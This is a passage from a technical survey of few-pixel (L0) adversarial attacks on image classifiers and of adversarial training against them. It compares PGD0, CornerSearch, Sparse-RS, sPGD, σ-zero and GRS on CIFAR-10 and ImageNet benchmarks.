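Pixel 1 raises the loss most when changed alone, but pixels 2 and 3 reinforce each other. Fully changing pixels 1 and 2 gives a loss of 1.8, changing pixels 1 and 3 gives 1.7, and changing pixels 2 and 3 gives 3.5.

PGD starts from zero, where the gradient is (1, 0.8, 0.7), and adds 0.1 times the gradient at each step. The projection then clips every change to at most 1 and keeps only the two largest.

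| Step | After the gradient step | After the projection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.10, 0.08, 0.07) | (0.10, 0.08, 0) |
| 2 | (0.20, 0.16, 0.086) | (0.20, 0.16, 0) |
| 5 | (0.50, 0.40, 0.134) | (0.50, 0.40, 0) |
| 13 | (1.10, 1.04, 0.262) | (1, 1, 0) |

As $z_2$ grows, the gradient for pixel 3 rises from 0.7 to 2.7 and becomes the largest of the three. Pixel 3 still never enters the support, because the projection resets it to zero after every step, and its change from a single step is smaller than the changes the other pixels have accumulated since the start. PGD stays at (1, 1, 0) with a loss of 1.8, about half the loss of the best pair.

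A larger step does not help. With a step size of 1, PGD reaches (1, 1, 0), and pixel 3 then enters the support. But it replaces pixel 2, which has the smaller gradient of the two pixels already there, and pixel 2 makes pixel 3 valuable. The next step brings pixel 2 back and drops pixel 3, so the attack alternates between losses of 1.8 and 1.7 forever.

The point (1, 1, 0) is a local maximum of the loss on this set. Small moves from it can only reduce $z_1$ or $z_2$, which lowers the loss. A continuous path to the best pair must take $z_1$ down to zero, where the loss is 0.8, before $z_3$ can rise. Restarts would solve the toy problem, since a run that starts with pixels 2 and 3 half changed stays on them and reaches 3.5. But with $5 \times 10^{41}$ supports, random restarts can try only a tiny fraction of them.

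### PGD with an exact projection

Croce and Hein built the L0 version of PGD, called PGD0, in the same 2019 paper. Each iteration takes a step along the whole gradient, divided by its L1 norm, and projects the result:

$$x^{t+1} = P_k\left(x^t + \eta\, \frac{\nabla L}{\|\nabla L\|_1}\right)$$

The projection $P_k$ first clips the stepped image $y$ to the pixel range, which gives $z^*$. It then computes, for each pixel $i$, how much closer to $y$ the result comes if that pixel may change:

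$$\phi_i = \|y_i - x_i\|^2 - \|y_i - z^*_i\|^2$$

PGD0 projects an image $y$ onto the threat set by keeping the $k$ pixels with the largest $\phi_i = \|y_i - x_i\|_2^2 - \|y_i - \mathrm{clip}(y_i)\|_2^2$, clipped to the valid pixel range, and restoring the others to their values in the original image $x$. Each norm runs over the three colour channels. The result is the exact nearest point in the threat set, including the pixel limits. PGD0 still gets stuck because the projection ranks pixels by how far they have moved, which can differ greatly from how much they add to the loss.

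Step sizes used in practice are large. For CIFAR-10, *Sparse-RS* (2020) set η to half the number of input values, so each step moves input values by 0.5 on average before the projection. On the three-pixel problem, this rule gives η = 1.5, and PGD0 reaches (1, 1, 0) in three steps and stays there.

### Testing single pixels, then combinations

CornerSearch, the other attack of Croce and Hein, uses only the class scores. It first tries every extreme change to each single pixel. A colour pixel has three channels, each of which can go to 0 or 1, so there are eight corners of the colour cube to try per pixel, or 8,192 altered versions of a CIFAR-10 image. For each wrong class, CornerSearch then ranks these changes by how far they move the scores towards that class, and it makes one more ranking for misclassification in general.

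It then combines changes from the top $N$ of a ranking. It draws $k$ of them at random, and the change in position $i$ has probability

$$P(i) = \frac{2N - 2i + 1}{N^2}$$

With $N = 100$, the setting for CIFAR-10, each draw picks the top-ranked change with a probability of about 2% and the last-ranked change with a probability of 0.01%. The attack tests up to 1,000 combinations per ranking, then raises $k$ by one and tries again until the model misclassifies an image or $k$ reaches its limit. No combination depends on an earlier one, so the attack cannot get stuck, and a GPU can test many at once.

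On the three-pixel problem with $N = 3$, CornerSearch draws pixels 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. Two draws select pixels 2 and 3 with probability 2 × 3/9 × 1/9, or about 7%, so CornerSearch needs 13.5 tries on average to find that pair.

CornerSearch had to change a median of 2 pixels to fool an undefended CIFAR-10 network on 1,000 test images. SparseFool, a gradient attack that uses the L1 norm instead of L0, had to change 12. When Croce and Hein limited the attacks to 100 pixels on a nine-class version of ImageNet, CornerSearch succeeded on 64.0% of images, SparseFool on 49.4% and PGD0 on 39.3%.

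The method measures the effect of each pixel at the original image and never updates the ranking, so a pixel that matters only together with others may never enter the top 100. It also needs many queries for large images. *Sparse-RS* reports 401,408 queries for the first phase alone on a standard ImageNet image, and up to 200,000 more for the combinations.

### Random search that keeps only improvements

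Sparse-RS uses neither gradients nor the exhaustive first phase. It starts with a random set of $k$ pixels. At each step, it restores some of them, chooses the same number of new pixels at random and sets each new one to a random corner of the colour cube. It keeps the result only if the loss improves. The number of pixels exchanged per step falls from many to one or two as the search proceeds.

The acceptance rule matters more than it may seem to. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) analyses a simple model in which γ of the image's $N$ pixels are helpful, each adds the same amount, and the attack succeeds once the support holds $r$ of them. If the support already holds $j$ helpful pixels, a random exchange of one pixel improves it when it removes a useless pixel and adds a helpful one. The probability is

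$$\frac{k - j}{k} \cdot \frac{\gamma - j}{N - k}$$

The expected number of steps is the sum of the reciprocals of these probabilities for $j$ up to $r - 1$. If 50 of 1,024 pixels are helpful, the attack needs 10 of them, and the budget is 20 pixels, the sum is about 300. An attack that gets no information from the gradient and accepts every new support would succeed at most about once in 70 million steps.

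The three-pixel problem is just as easy for random search. From (1, 1, 0), a random exchange removes pixel 1 or pixel 2 with equal probability and sets pixel 3 to 0 or 1. One exchange in four gives a loss of 3.5, and the search rejects the others.

The exchange moves the search directly from one box to another, so it never has to pass through the low-loss images between them. Random search can still stop at a support that no single exchange improves. It also needs many queries when only a few of the possible exchanges help, which is more likely in larger images.

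### A trained mask beside the values

*Sparse-PGD* brings the gradient back without projecting the perturbation itself. Its attack, sPGD, writes the perturbation as a product of two parts:

$$\delta = p \odot m$$

The array $p$ holds a value for every colour channel of every pixel. The mask $m$ is one for each pixel in the support and zero for every other pixel, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The pixel limits are the only constraint on $p$, so sPGD updates it with the same sign step and clipping as L∞ PGD.

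A gradient cannot move a mask of zeros and ones, so sPGD attaches a continuous score $\tilde{m}_i$ to each pixel. At every step, it does the following:

1. It calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to δ.
2. It updates the values $p$ with a sign step.
3. It multiplies the gradient by $p$ and by the slope of a sigmoid, a smooth curve from 0 to 1, and raises the scores in that direction.
4. It sets the mask to one for the $k$ pixels with the highest scores.

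The top-$k$ choice has no useful derivative, so step 3 omits it and treats the mask as the sigmoid of the scores. This is a relaxation because it replaces a discrete choice with continuous scores.

The scores give a pixel outside the support a memory that it lacks in PGD0. In the three-pixel problem, suppose that all three values in $p$ are already 1, the scores are (0.2, 0.1, 0) and the step size is 0.1. Leaving out the sigmoid and the normalization of the step, the attack proceeds as follows:

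| Support | Gradient | New scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (1, 0.8, 2.7) | (0.30, 0.18, 0.27) |
| 1 and 3 | (1, 2.8, 0.7) | (0.40, 0.46, 0.34) |
| 1 and 2 | (1, 0.8, 2.7) | (0.50, 0.54, 0.61) |
| 2 and 3 | (1, 2.8, 2.7) | (0.60, 0.82, 0.88) |

The attack alternates between the two poor pairs, as PGD does with a large step. But pixel 2 gets a high score whenever pixel 3 is in the support, and vice versa, and after three steps both have higher accumulated scores than pixel 1.

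On real images, the mask often stops changing because small changes in the scores don't change their order. If the mask stays the same for three steps in a row and the attack has not succeeded, sPGD draws new random scores.

A second problem is that the true gradient with respect to the values $p$ is zero for every pixel outside the support, so those pixels keep their initial values. sPGD therefore has a second version that updates the values of all pixels by weighting the gradient by the sigmoid of the scores instead of the mask. The first version (projected) makes better use of the current support and the second (unprojected) explores more, but neither is stronger on every model.

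*Sparse-PGD* also introduced an ensemble, sparse-AutoAttack (sAA). It runs the unprojected and projected versions of the attack and Sparse-RS for 10,000 iterations each, and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Adaptive step sizes and momentum, which help APGD in the other norms, did not help for L0, so sAA uses fixed steps.

### A smooth stand-in for the count

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, took another route. Their attack, also called σ-zero, has no fixed budget and searches for the smallest successful change. It minimizes the sum of two terms. The first is zero once the model misclassifies the image and at least one otherwise, and the second is a smooth approximation of the number of changed inputs, divided by the number of inputs $d$:

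$$\hat{\ell}_0(\delta) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001$$

A change of 0.01 counts as about 0.09 of a changed input, a change of 0.1 as 0.91 and a change of 1 as 0.999. Unlike the true count, this function has a gradient. The gradient is strongest for changes of about 0.02 and almost vanishes for large ones, so the second term pushes small changes towards zero and has little effect on large ones.

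Gradient descent on this objective makes many changes tiny but not exactly zero, and in the σ-zero paper's tests it changed every input. σ-zero therefore sets every change smaller than a threshold τ to zero after each step. The threshold starts at 0.3. It rises while the image is adversarial, which forces the attack to use fewer changes, and falls when the image is not. The first step moves the input with the largest gradient by 1, and the step size then shrinks gradually.

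The threshold acts partly like the projection in PGD0, since an input that starts from zero must exceed τ in a single step to survive. But any number of inputs can exceed τ and stay, so a new one does not have to displace an old one. In the three-pixel problem, pixels 2 and 3 could both enter while pixel 1 is still there, and the attack could remove pixel 1 later.

### Pixels and colour values

σ-zero counts colour values, of which a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. Croce and Hein, *Sparse-RS* and *Sparse-PGD* count pixels and treat a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values changes. The same $k$ then describes two different threat sets.

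Changing $k$ colour values alters at most $k$ pixels, and changing $k$ pixels alters at most $3k$ colour values. A model's true robust accuracy at a budget of 24 colour values therefore lies between its true robust accuracies at 24 and 8 pixels, which is a wide range. On an ImageNet transformer, for example, accuracy under sAA falls from 46.1% at 20 pixels to 28.4% at 50.

Whether an attack counts changed pixels or changed colour values also affects its search. An attack that minimizes the number of changed colour values does not favour changing all three channels of the same pixel, so it may spread 30 changes over 30 pixels when 10 pixels would be enough. Under a budget of 20 pixels, the first perturbation is too large and the second is allowed.

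### How far apart the attacks are

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* has the widest comparison of attacks under a pixel budget, with all of them run on the same models for 10,000 iterations or queries each. The table shows robust accuracy in percent for some of those models, on 1,000 or 2,000 test images. The sPGD column gives the better of the attack's two versions. The last column is GRS, the attack the paper proposes.

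| Model | Pixels | PGD0 | σ-zero | sPGD | Sparse-RS | sAA | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 5 | 23.5 | 26.7 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ training, ResNet | 20 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ training, transformer | 20 | 23.4 | 28.3 | 9.7 | 16.3 | 8.9 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 training, ResNet | 20 | 15.1 | 26.9 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
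| CIFAR-10, trained on sPGD | 20 | 75.7 | 78.4 | 75.0 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 34.8 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 50 | 48.2 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| ImageNet, L∞ training, ResNet-50 | 50 | 36.6 | 8.1 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 7.6 | 7.7 |
| ImageNet, L∞ training, transformer | 50 | 55.1 | 37.2 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 |

PGD0 overestimates robust accuracy by at least 10 points in every row. On the undefended ImageNet model it gives 48.2%, compared with 2.6% under sAA, so an evaluator who used only PGD0 would have judged an undefended network substantially robust. CornerSearch is no more reliable at 20 pixels. For the L∞-trained ResNet in the second row, *Sparse-PGD* reports 26.7% under CornerSearch on 1,000 images and 6.1% under a tuned Sparse-RS on the whole test set. Attacking 1,000 images on one of the paper's L0-trained models took 604 minutes with CornerSearch, 750 with PGD0, 59 with Sparse-RS,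 and about 45 with each version of sPGD.

Whether sPGD or Sparse-RS is the stronger attack depends on how the model was trained. Of the twelve CIFAR-10 models in the comparison, sPGD is stronger on all four with L2 training and on the L∞-trained transformer. Sparse-RS is stronger on the undefended network, the other four L∞-trained models and the two trained against sPGD. *Sparse-PGD* had found much the same pattern, with sPGD also stronger on the two L1-trained models it tested. On Croce and Hein's network, which was trained against L1-APGD, sPGD left 17.9% accuracy and Sparse-RS left 25.0%.

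Sparse-RS also loses ground to sPGD as the pixel budget grows. On the five ImageNet models, it beats sPGD on four at 20 pixels, on two at 50 and on none at 100. A plausible reason is that a larger budget allows many more combinations of pixels than 10,000 random tries can explore. *Sparse-PGD* found the gradient-based sPGD far ahead below about 1,000 iterations on every model it compared except its own L0-trained ones. This comparison somewhat favours sPGD, because each of its iterations needs a forward and a backward pass, while Sparse-RS needs only a forward pass.

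σ-zero does poorly on CIFAR-10 in this table, yet Cinà and colleagues had found it stronger than PGD0, Sparse-RS and both versions of sPGD in 17 of 18 comparisons. They counted colour values and gave the gradient attacks 1,000 steps and Sparse-RS 2,000. At a budget of 24 colour values on an L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network, σ-zero succeeded on 77.1% of images, Sparse-RS on 72.5%, sPGD on 66.4% and PGD0 on 38.2%. On the network trained on L1-APGD, the figures were 38.7%, 30.9%, 36.2% and 23.0%.

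The different ways of counting probably explain part of the reversal, since each comparison used the one its strongest attacks were designed for. They may not explain all of it, because σ-zero matched GRS on two L∞-trained ImageNet networks even under a pixel budget. The longer runs also help attacks that keep exploring, such as Sparse-RS and sPGD with its random restarts. Nobody has varied the way of counting and the number of steps separately on the same models.

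Scionis and colleagues also count colour values, and σ-zero receives most of the queries in their L0 ensembles (3,200 of 4,000 in one version, including restarts). On models not used to build the ensembles, the 12,000-query version scored between 98.1% and 99.8% of the best result from their pool of attacks. But the pool contains only gradient attacks, and they acknowledge that it cannot faithfully evaluate models that hide their gradients. Their ranking places a CIFAR-10 model trained on sPGD first for L0 robustness. In the pixel comparison, that model kept 85.8% accuracy under σ-zero but only 61.4% under Sparse-RS, a search attack. A pool with a search attack might still rank the model first, but the measured robustness would probably be much lower.

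### What the gradient can tell about a pixel

The trap in the three-pixel problem arises from an interaction between pixels, while the gradient itself is correct. In real networks, the gradient can also be wrong about a single pixel. Let $m$ be the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, so that the attack succeeds when $m$ is negative. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* bounds the error of the linear prediction for a change $v$ to one pixel:

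$$\left| \Delta m - g_i^\top v \right| \le \frac{\lambda_i C}{2}$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the margin at pixel $i$, $C$ is the number of colour channels and $\lambda_i$ limits how fast the gradient changes as the pixel changes. The bound follows from the second-order error, $\lambda_i \|v\|^2 / 2$, because each channel moves by at most 1, so $\|v\|^2 \le C$. For the same pixel and an L∞ change of 8/255, the bound would be about 1,000 times smaller. A full pixel change is too large for the linear approximation to be reliable, and an attack that uses the pixel fully cannot take a smaller step.

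The paper then tested the predictions at the images a search passes through on its way to an adversarial example. The correlation between the predicted and true effects of adding a pixel ranged from 0.10 to 0.28 on nine publicly available robust CIFAR-10 models, and from −0.21 to 0.04 on the ImageNet models. On two L∞-trained ImageNet networks, the top 0.1% of pixels were predicted to lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but they raised it by 0.02 to 0.05. The loss was also least linear in the pixels with the largest gradients.

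Some of the gradient's information was more reliable. Its sign picks one of the eight corners for a new pixel, and on the robust CIFAR-10 models that corner was the best in 26% to 36% of cases, compared with 12.5% by chance. The gradient also predicted the effect of removing a pixel much better than the effect of adding one. On the robust ImageNet models, the rank correlation between predicted and true effects was 0.63 to 0.65 for removal and at most 0.12 for addition. A plausible reason is that the attack measures the gradient at an image that already includes the pixel to be removed.

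GRS (Gradient-guided Random Search) uses the gradient only where these measurements support it. Like Sparse-RS, it exchanges pixels and keeps an exchange only if the margin falls. It draws the pixels to add and remove with probability proportional to $e^{s/T}$, where $s$ is the pixel's predicted usefulness in standard deviations from the average and $T$ is a temperature. For additions, $T$ is 4, so a pixel ten standard deviations above the average is about 12 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. At $T = 1$, it would be about 22,000 times as likely, and the search would keep proposing the same few unreliable pixels. For removals, where the predictions are better, $T$ is 1. The sign of the gradient sets the value of each new pixel. GRS does not propose a pixel again until it has accepted another exchange.

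In 17 of 18 main settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, GRS was at least as strong as the best single attack in sAA, and either stronger than the whole ensemble or within one point of it. It was significantly stronger than sAA in eight settings and significantly weaker in one, the L2-trained ResNet in the table. GRS uses the equivalent of 30,000 forward passes per image, while sAA can use up to 70,000. The developers of GRS ran the comparison and chose three of the attack's settings from nine variants on two ImageNet models, but they tested on separate images.

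In an ablation of GRS, accepting every exchange, as PGD0 and sPGD do, raised robust accuracy on five CIFAR-10 models by 11.5 to 29.2 points. In an earlier version of GRS, choosing pixels at random instead of using the gradient raised it by only 0.5 to 1.3 points.

None of these attacks finds the worst case on every image. On the ImageNet transformer at 50 pixels, accuracy was 28.4% under sAA and 26.4% under GRS, but only 23.4% of the images were classified correctly under both. On the L∞-trained CIFAR-10 ResNet, the corresponding figures were 6.3%, 4.6% and 3.8%.

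## Training against few-pixel attacks

Croce and Hein designed PGD0 for both adversarial training and testing. Training needs only an attack that returns allowed images, and PGD0's exact projection ensures that it does. But PGD0 tends to get stuck on a poor choice of pixels, so training on it carries the same risk as training on SLIDE.

### Networks trained on PGD0

*Sparse-PGD* reports how such networks hold up against stronger attacks. The networks are PreActResNet-18s, a small residual architecture, trained with the settings of Croce and Hein and one of two losses. Plain adversarial training uses the loss on the attacked image. TRADES, a common alternative, uses the sum of the loss on the unaltered image and a penalty for any difference between the predictions on the unaltered and attacked images. The table shows accuracy in percent, with each network trained and tested with the same pixel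 budget.

| Dataset | Pixels | Training loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under PGD0 | Robust accuracy under sAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | plain | 85.8 | 66.1 | 15.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | TRADES | 90.6 | 72.1 | 13.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15 | plain | 83.7 | 62.9 | 5.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15 | TRADES | 90.5 | 63.6 | 7.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | plain | 77.5 | 56.0 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | TRADES | 90.0 | 61.1 | 4.5 |
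| CIFAR-100 | 10 | plain | 66.1 | 29.9 | 6.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | TRADES | 70.7 | 46.3 | 10.2 |

The PGD0 evaluation ran one untargeted attack and one targeted attack towards each of the nine most likely wrong classes, with 300 steps per attack and five restarts. The 56.0% robust accuracy therefore does not come from stopping PGD0 too early. On the same network, Sparse-RS alone reduced robust accuracy to 2.9%.

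On CIFAR-10, the networks trained on PGD0 were less robust to few-pixel attacks than networks trained without them. When sAA could change 20 pixels, four L∞-trained networks had between 5.3% and 6.7% accuracy, and two L1-trained networks had about 17%. PGD0 training did no better on larger images. The network's accuracy under attack was 1.8% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where 200 of about 50,000 pixels could be changed, and 0.0% on a set of traffic signs, where 600 pixels could be changed.

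L1 training on SLIDE had the same outcome. *Sparse-PGD* reports only final accuracies, so it is unclear whether these networks lost their robustness suddenly, as the SLIDE-trained network did, or never had any.

### Training on sPGD

The 10,000 iterations that sPGD runs in an evaluation are far too slow for training. Sparse-RS is no substitute. With 20 iterations per image, training on it gave only trivial robustness. sPGD is much stronger in short runs, so its developers cut it to 20 iterations and made three other changes:

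- For each batch, they pick the projected or the unprojected version at random, which costs no more than using one of them throughout.
- They let the attack change more pixels than the test allows, usually six times as many. A network meant to resist 20 changed pixels trains against 120.
- They draw new random scores only after the mask has stayed the same for 10 iterations, instead of 3. A 20-step attack that restarts often has no time to make use of the pixels it has found.

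Adversarial training with the sparse-PGD attack is called sAT, or sTRADES when it uses the TRADES loss. On CIFAR-10, when an attacker could change up to 20 pixels, networks trained with either method were far more robust than those trained on PGD0.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD0 | Better version of sPGD | Sparse-RS | sAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD0, plain | 77.5 | 56.0 | 9.9 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
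| PGD0, TRADES | 90.0 | 61.1 | 27.3 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| sAT | 84.5 | 78.0 | 75.3 | 36.2 | 36.2 |
| sTRADES | 89.8 | 86.1 | 81.7 | 61.8 | 61.7 |

sTRADES was ahead of sAT in every comparison on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The developers describe sAT training as relatively unstable, and their figures agree. The sAT network trained for a budget of 15 pixels kept 37.6% under sAA, barely more than the 36.2% that the other network kept at 20 pixels.

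All three changes to the attack mattered when the developers varied each one for sTRADES and measured robust accuracy under sAA at 20 pixels. Training with the projected version alone gave 41.5%, and the unprojected version alone gave 39.4%. Switching between them every five epochs gave 51.5%, and choosing at random for each batch gave 61.7%. Training with 20 pixels instead of 120 gave 34.0%, and with 200 pixels 55.5%. Redrawing the attack's scores after 3 unchanged iterations instead of 10 gave 51.7%.

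sPGD training still hides part of a network's weakness from sPGD, which is far weaker than Sparse-RS on both networks. *Sparse-PGD* attributes this kind of masking to the non-convex threat set, where the projection often pushes updates away from the direction of the gradient. That cannot be the whole reason, because sPGD uses the same projection on L1-trained networks and beats Sparse-RS there.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* suggests that the problem is the gradient itself. On the sAT and sTRADES networks, the pixels that the gradient ranked higher as candidates to add tended to do less damage. Exchanges on these networks also succeeded only 0.84 to 0.90 times as often when the new pixel's value came from the sign of the gradient as when it was a random corner of the colour cube. On nine other robust CIFAR-10 networks, the ratio was 1.3 to 3.0.

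### The same budget in solid blocks

*Sparse-PGD* also tested these networks with perturbations confined to square patches. It treats patches as a different threat and concludes that networks have trouble with types of perturbation they did not train on. But some of these patch attacks are also allowed under the 20-pixel budget, because two patches of 3 × 3 pixels cover at most 18 pixels.

The sTRADES network kept 61.7% accuracy when sAA could change any 20 pixels and 46.7% when the patch version of sAA could change two 3 × 3 patches, which cover at most 18 pixels. Its true robust accuracy at 20 pixels is therefore at most about 47%. The gap is much wider on the 100-class subset of ImageNet, where the sAT network kept 61.2% with 200 free pixels and 10.0% with two 10 × 10 patches, which also cover at most 200 pixels. Clean accuracies match between the free-pixel and patch experiments, so both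 appear to use the same networks.

On undefended networks, free-pixel attacks lower accuracy more than patch attacks, as expected. The CIFAR-10 network kept 0.0% accuracy with 20 free pixels and 1.7% with two small patches. Free-pixel attacks miss the damaging patches only on networks trained against free-pixel attacks.

Solid blocks are a tiny part of the threat set. A 3 × 3 patch has 900 possible positions in a CIFAR-10 image, which gives about 400,000 pairs of patches, compared with 5 × 10⁴¹ possible sets of 20 pixels. A search that exchanges scattered pixels is unlikely to assemble a filled square. Training on scattered pixels may also teach a network to discount isolated odd values, as a smoothing filter would, and that gives little protection against a block.

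The patch attack also changed colour values in smaller steps, 1/80 of the pixel range instead of the quarter used by the free-pixel version. On the sTRADES network, accuracy under a single 5 × 5 patch was 26.7% with the small step and 58.1% with the large one. The developers tuned the free-pixel step size on an L1-trained network, where it hardly mattered, so sPGD's steps may be too coarse for networks trained against it.

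Training on patches helped against patches. A CIFAR-10 network trained on 3 × 3 patches kept 72.3% against two of them.

### One-step training

sPGD training is slow even with 20 steps. Zhong and colleagues measured 5 hours and 16 minutes for sAT on CIFAR-10 and almost 325 hours on the ImageNet subset. When they used a single step instead, robust accuracy under sAA at 20 pixels fell from 36.2% to 0.0% for sAT and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES.

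Zhong and colleagues call the sAT result catastrophic overfitting, but it looked different from the sudden collapse in other norms. In the L0 runs, accuracy on unaltered images swung widely throughout training, even late, when the learning rate was low. Accuracy was higher on the attacked training images than on the unaltered ones. Random starting points, which help in the other norms, did not help, and training with 40 or 120 pixels did not prevent the failure.

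Earlier research on L∞ and L2 training attributed the collapse to perturbations of the wrong size. The network learns to classify the image at the end of the step correctly but misclassifies images partway there, so shrinking the perturbation reveals the weakness. Zhong and colleagues tested whether this explanation holds for L0. They took one-step sPGD perturbations of 20 pixels, multiplied them by a factor between 0 and 1, and measured the accuracy of the failed sAT networks on the resulting images.

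| Pixels in training | Factor 0 (unaltered) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | sAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 77.5 | 69.8 | 69.1 | 80.4 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 0.0 |
| 40 | 70.2 | 63.1 | 64.3 | 79.8 | 87.4 | 89.6 | 0.0 |
| 120 | 32.5 | 26.5 | 24.5 | 41.5 | 65.2 | 67.6 | 0.0 |

Shrinking the changes lowered accuracy by at most 8.4 points, while sAA reduced it to zero. The full perturbation raised accuracy by 13 points on the first network. The attack uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the network may have learned to infer the label from the changed pixels.

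Zhong and colleagues then compared the pixels changed by one-step sPGD with those changed by sAA and found almost no overlap. They concluded that the one-step attack fails mainly because it changes the wrong pixels, rather than because of the size of the changes. The failure of remedies developed for L∞ training indirectly supports this. GradAlign, which penalizes differences between the gradients at nearby images, left 0.0% robust accuracy, and so did ATTA, which carries perturbations over from one epoch to the next.

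The experiments rule out one kind of wrong value, a change in the right direction that is too large, but not others. Each new pixel has three colour values, so the one-step attack might choose a good pixel but the wrong colour. The direct test would keep the pixels that the one-step attack selected and optimize only their values over many steps. If the attack still failed, the choice of pixels would be the cause. Zhong and colleagues report no such test.

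The comparison of positions is also weaker than it looks. Many different sets of 20 pixels can fool the same network, so two successful attacks could share almost no pixels. Zhong and colleagues made the comparison on networks trained with 20 steps rather than on the networks that had failed.

### Why the training loss might be rough

The second part of their explanation concerns the training loss as a function of the network's parameters θ. A small change in θ can make a different perturbation the worst one for an image, and the gradient used for training then jumps. Zhong and colleagues bound the size of the jump:

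$$\|\nabla_\theta L_\varepsilon(x,\theta_1) - \nabla_\theta L_\varepsilon(x,\theta_2)\| \;\le\; L_{\theta\theta}\,\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\| + L_{\theta x}\,\|\delta_1 - \delta_2\| + 4L_\theta$$

Here $L_\varepsilon$ is the worst-case loss, and $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the worst perturbations at $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. The constants limit how fast the network's class scores change with the parameters ($L_\theta$) and how fast the gradient of those scores changes with the parameters ($L_{\theta\theta}$) and with the input ($L_{\theta x}$). As $\theta_2$ approaches $\theta_1$, only the first term vanishes. The farther apart two worst perturbations can be, the larger the possible jump.

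That distance depends on the threat set. For CIFAR-10 and the usual training budgets, the greatest distances between two allowed perturbations are as follows.

| Threat set in training | Greatest L1 distance | Greatest L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| L0, 120 pixels (360 colour values) | 720 | 26.8 |
| L∞, radius 8/255 | 193 | 3.5 |
| L2, radius 0.5 | 55 | 1.0 |
| L1, radius 24 | 48 | 6.9 |
| L0, 1 pixel | 6 | 2.4 |

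The paper's appendix lists L1 distances of 24 for the L1 set and 1 for the L2 set, but both are too low. Two L1 perturbations of size 24 can be 48 apart, and an L2 difference of length 1 spread evenly over all 3,072 values gives an L1 distance of about 55. The distance for 120 pixels is still by far the greatest after these corrections.

Zhong and colleagues also measured the roughness by estimating the largest eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to θ, which show how sharply the loss curves. The eigenvalues were larger for L0 than for the other norms, even when the attack could change only one pixel. The average difference between the parameter gradients produced by a one-step attack and by a long one was 15.8 for a single-pixel L0 attack and below 0.001 for each of the other norms.

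The single-pixel results are hard to reconcile with the bound. Two L1 or L∞ perturbations can be farther apart than two one-pixel perturbations can, so if smoothness depended only on distance, the L0 loss would be smoother than the L1 and L∞ losses. Something else must make the L0 loss rough, such as the network responding very sharply to a full change in one pixel.

The roughness may also be partly a result of the training failure, not only a cause. In these comparisons, the L0 network was trained on one-step sPGD and suffered catastrophic overfitting, while the L1, L2 and L∞ networks trained successfully. A network that has overfitted to a one-step attack will have a very different loss under a many-step attack, so its gradients will differ too.

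sAT normally stops attacking an image as soon as the network misclassifies it. When Zhong and colleagues removed this early stopping and trained with 40-pixel attacks, the 20-step version also suffered catastrophic overfitting, and its gradients became much larger. Because removing early stopping lets the attack do more damage to each image, a weak attack with badly chosen pixels cannot be the only cause of the overfitting. A loss that is too hard to optimize becomes a more plausible explanation.

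### Smoothing the loss

The remedy, Fast-LS-l0, keeps the one-step attack and changes the loss and the training images. It combines three existing techniques:

- TRADES adds the loss on the unaltered image to the training objective.
- Self-adaptive training replaces the fixed label with a soft label, which spreads some of the weight over other classes. From the middle of training, each new label is 90% of the old one and 10% of the network's current prediction.
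- N-FGSM adds random noise to the image before the attack. In the L0 version, the noise changes a random number of pixels, up to twice the training budget.

Zhong and colleagues proved that the first two techniques lower bounds on how abruptly the loss can change. A simple version of the TRADES idea gives weight $\alpha$ to the adversarial loss and $1 - \alpha$ to the clean loss. The last two terms of the bound then become

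$$\alpha L_{\theta x}\,\|\delta_1 - \delta_2\| + 2(1+\alpha)L_\theta$$

With their setting of $\alpha = 0.75$, the distance term falls by a quarter and the constant term falls from 4 to 3.5 times $L_\theta$. Soft labels affect a simpler bound, on how fast the loss itself changes with θ. Only classes whose predicted probability rises contribute to that bound, each in proportion to its weight in the label. The probabilities add up to 1, so they cannot all rise together, and a label that spreads its weight never has a higher bound than one that puts it all on the correct class.

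The next table shows the robust accuracy, in percent, of one-step training on CIFAR-10 under sAA at 20 pixels. The weighted loss is the mix of clean and adversarial loss just described.

| Added technique | sAT | Weighted loss | sTRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 2.6 | 31.0 |
| Noise | 0.3 | 17.5 | 46.9 |
| Self-adaptive labels | 29.3 | 30.3 | 61.4 |
| Both | 43.8 | 39.2 | 63.0 |

The weighted loss alone did not prevent the collapse, although it acts on the term that distinguishes L0 from the other norms. Self-adaptive labels prevented it but hardly changed the eigenvalues. Ordinary label smoothing, which gives every wrong class the same small weight, left 0.0% robust accuracy, even though the proof about soft labels also covers it. The remedy works, but the theory does not explain which parts of it work. Self-adaptive labels may help because, unlike ordinary smoothing, they follow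 the network's own predictions.

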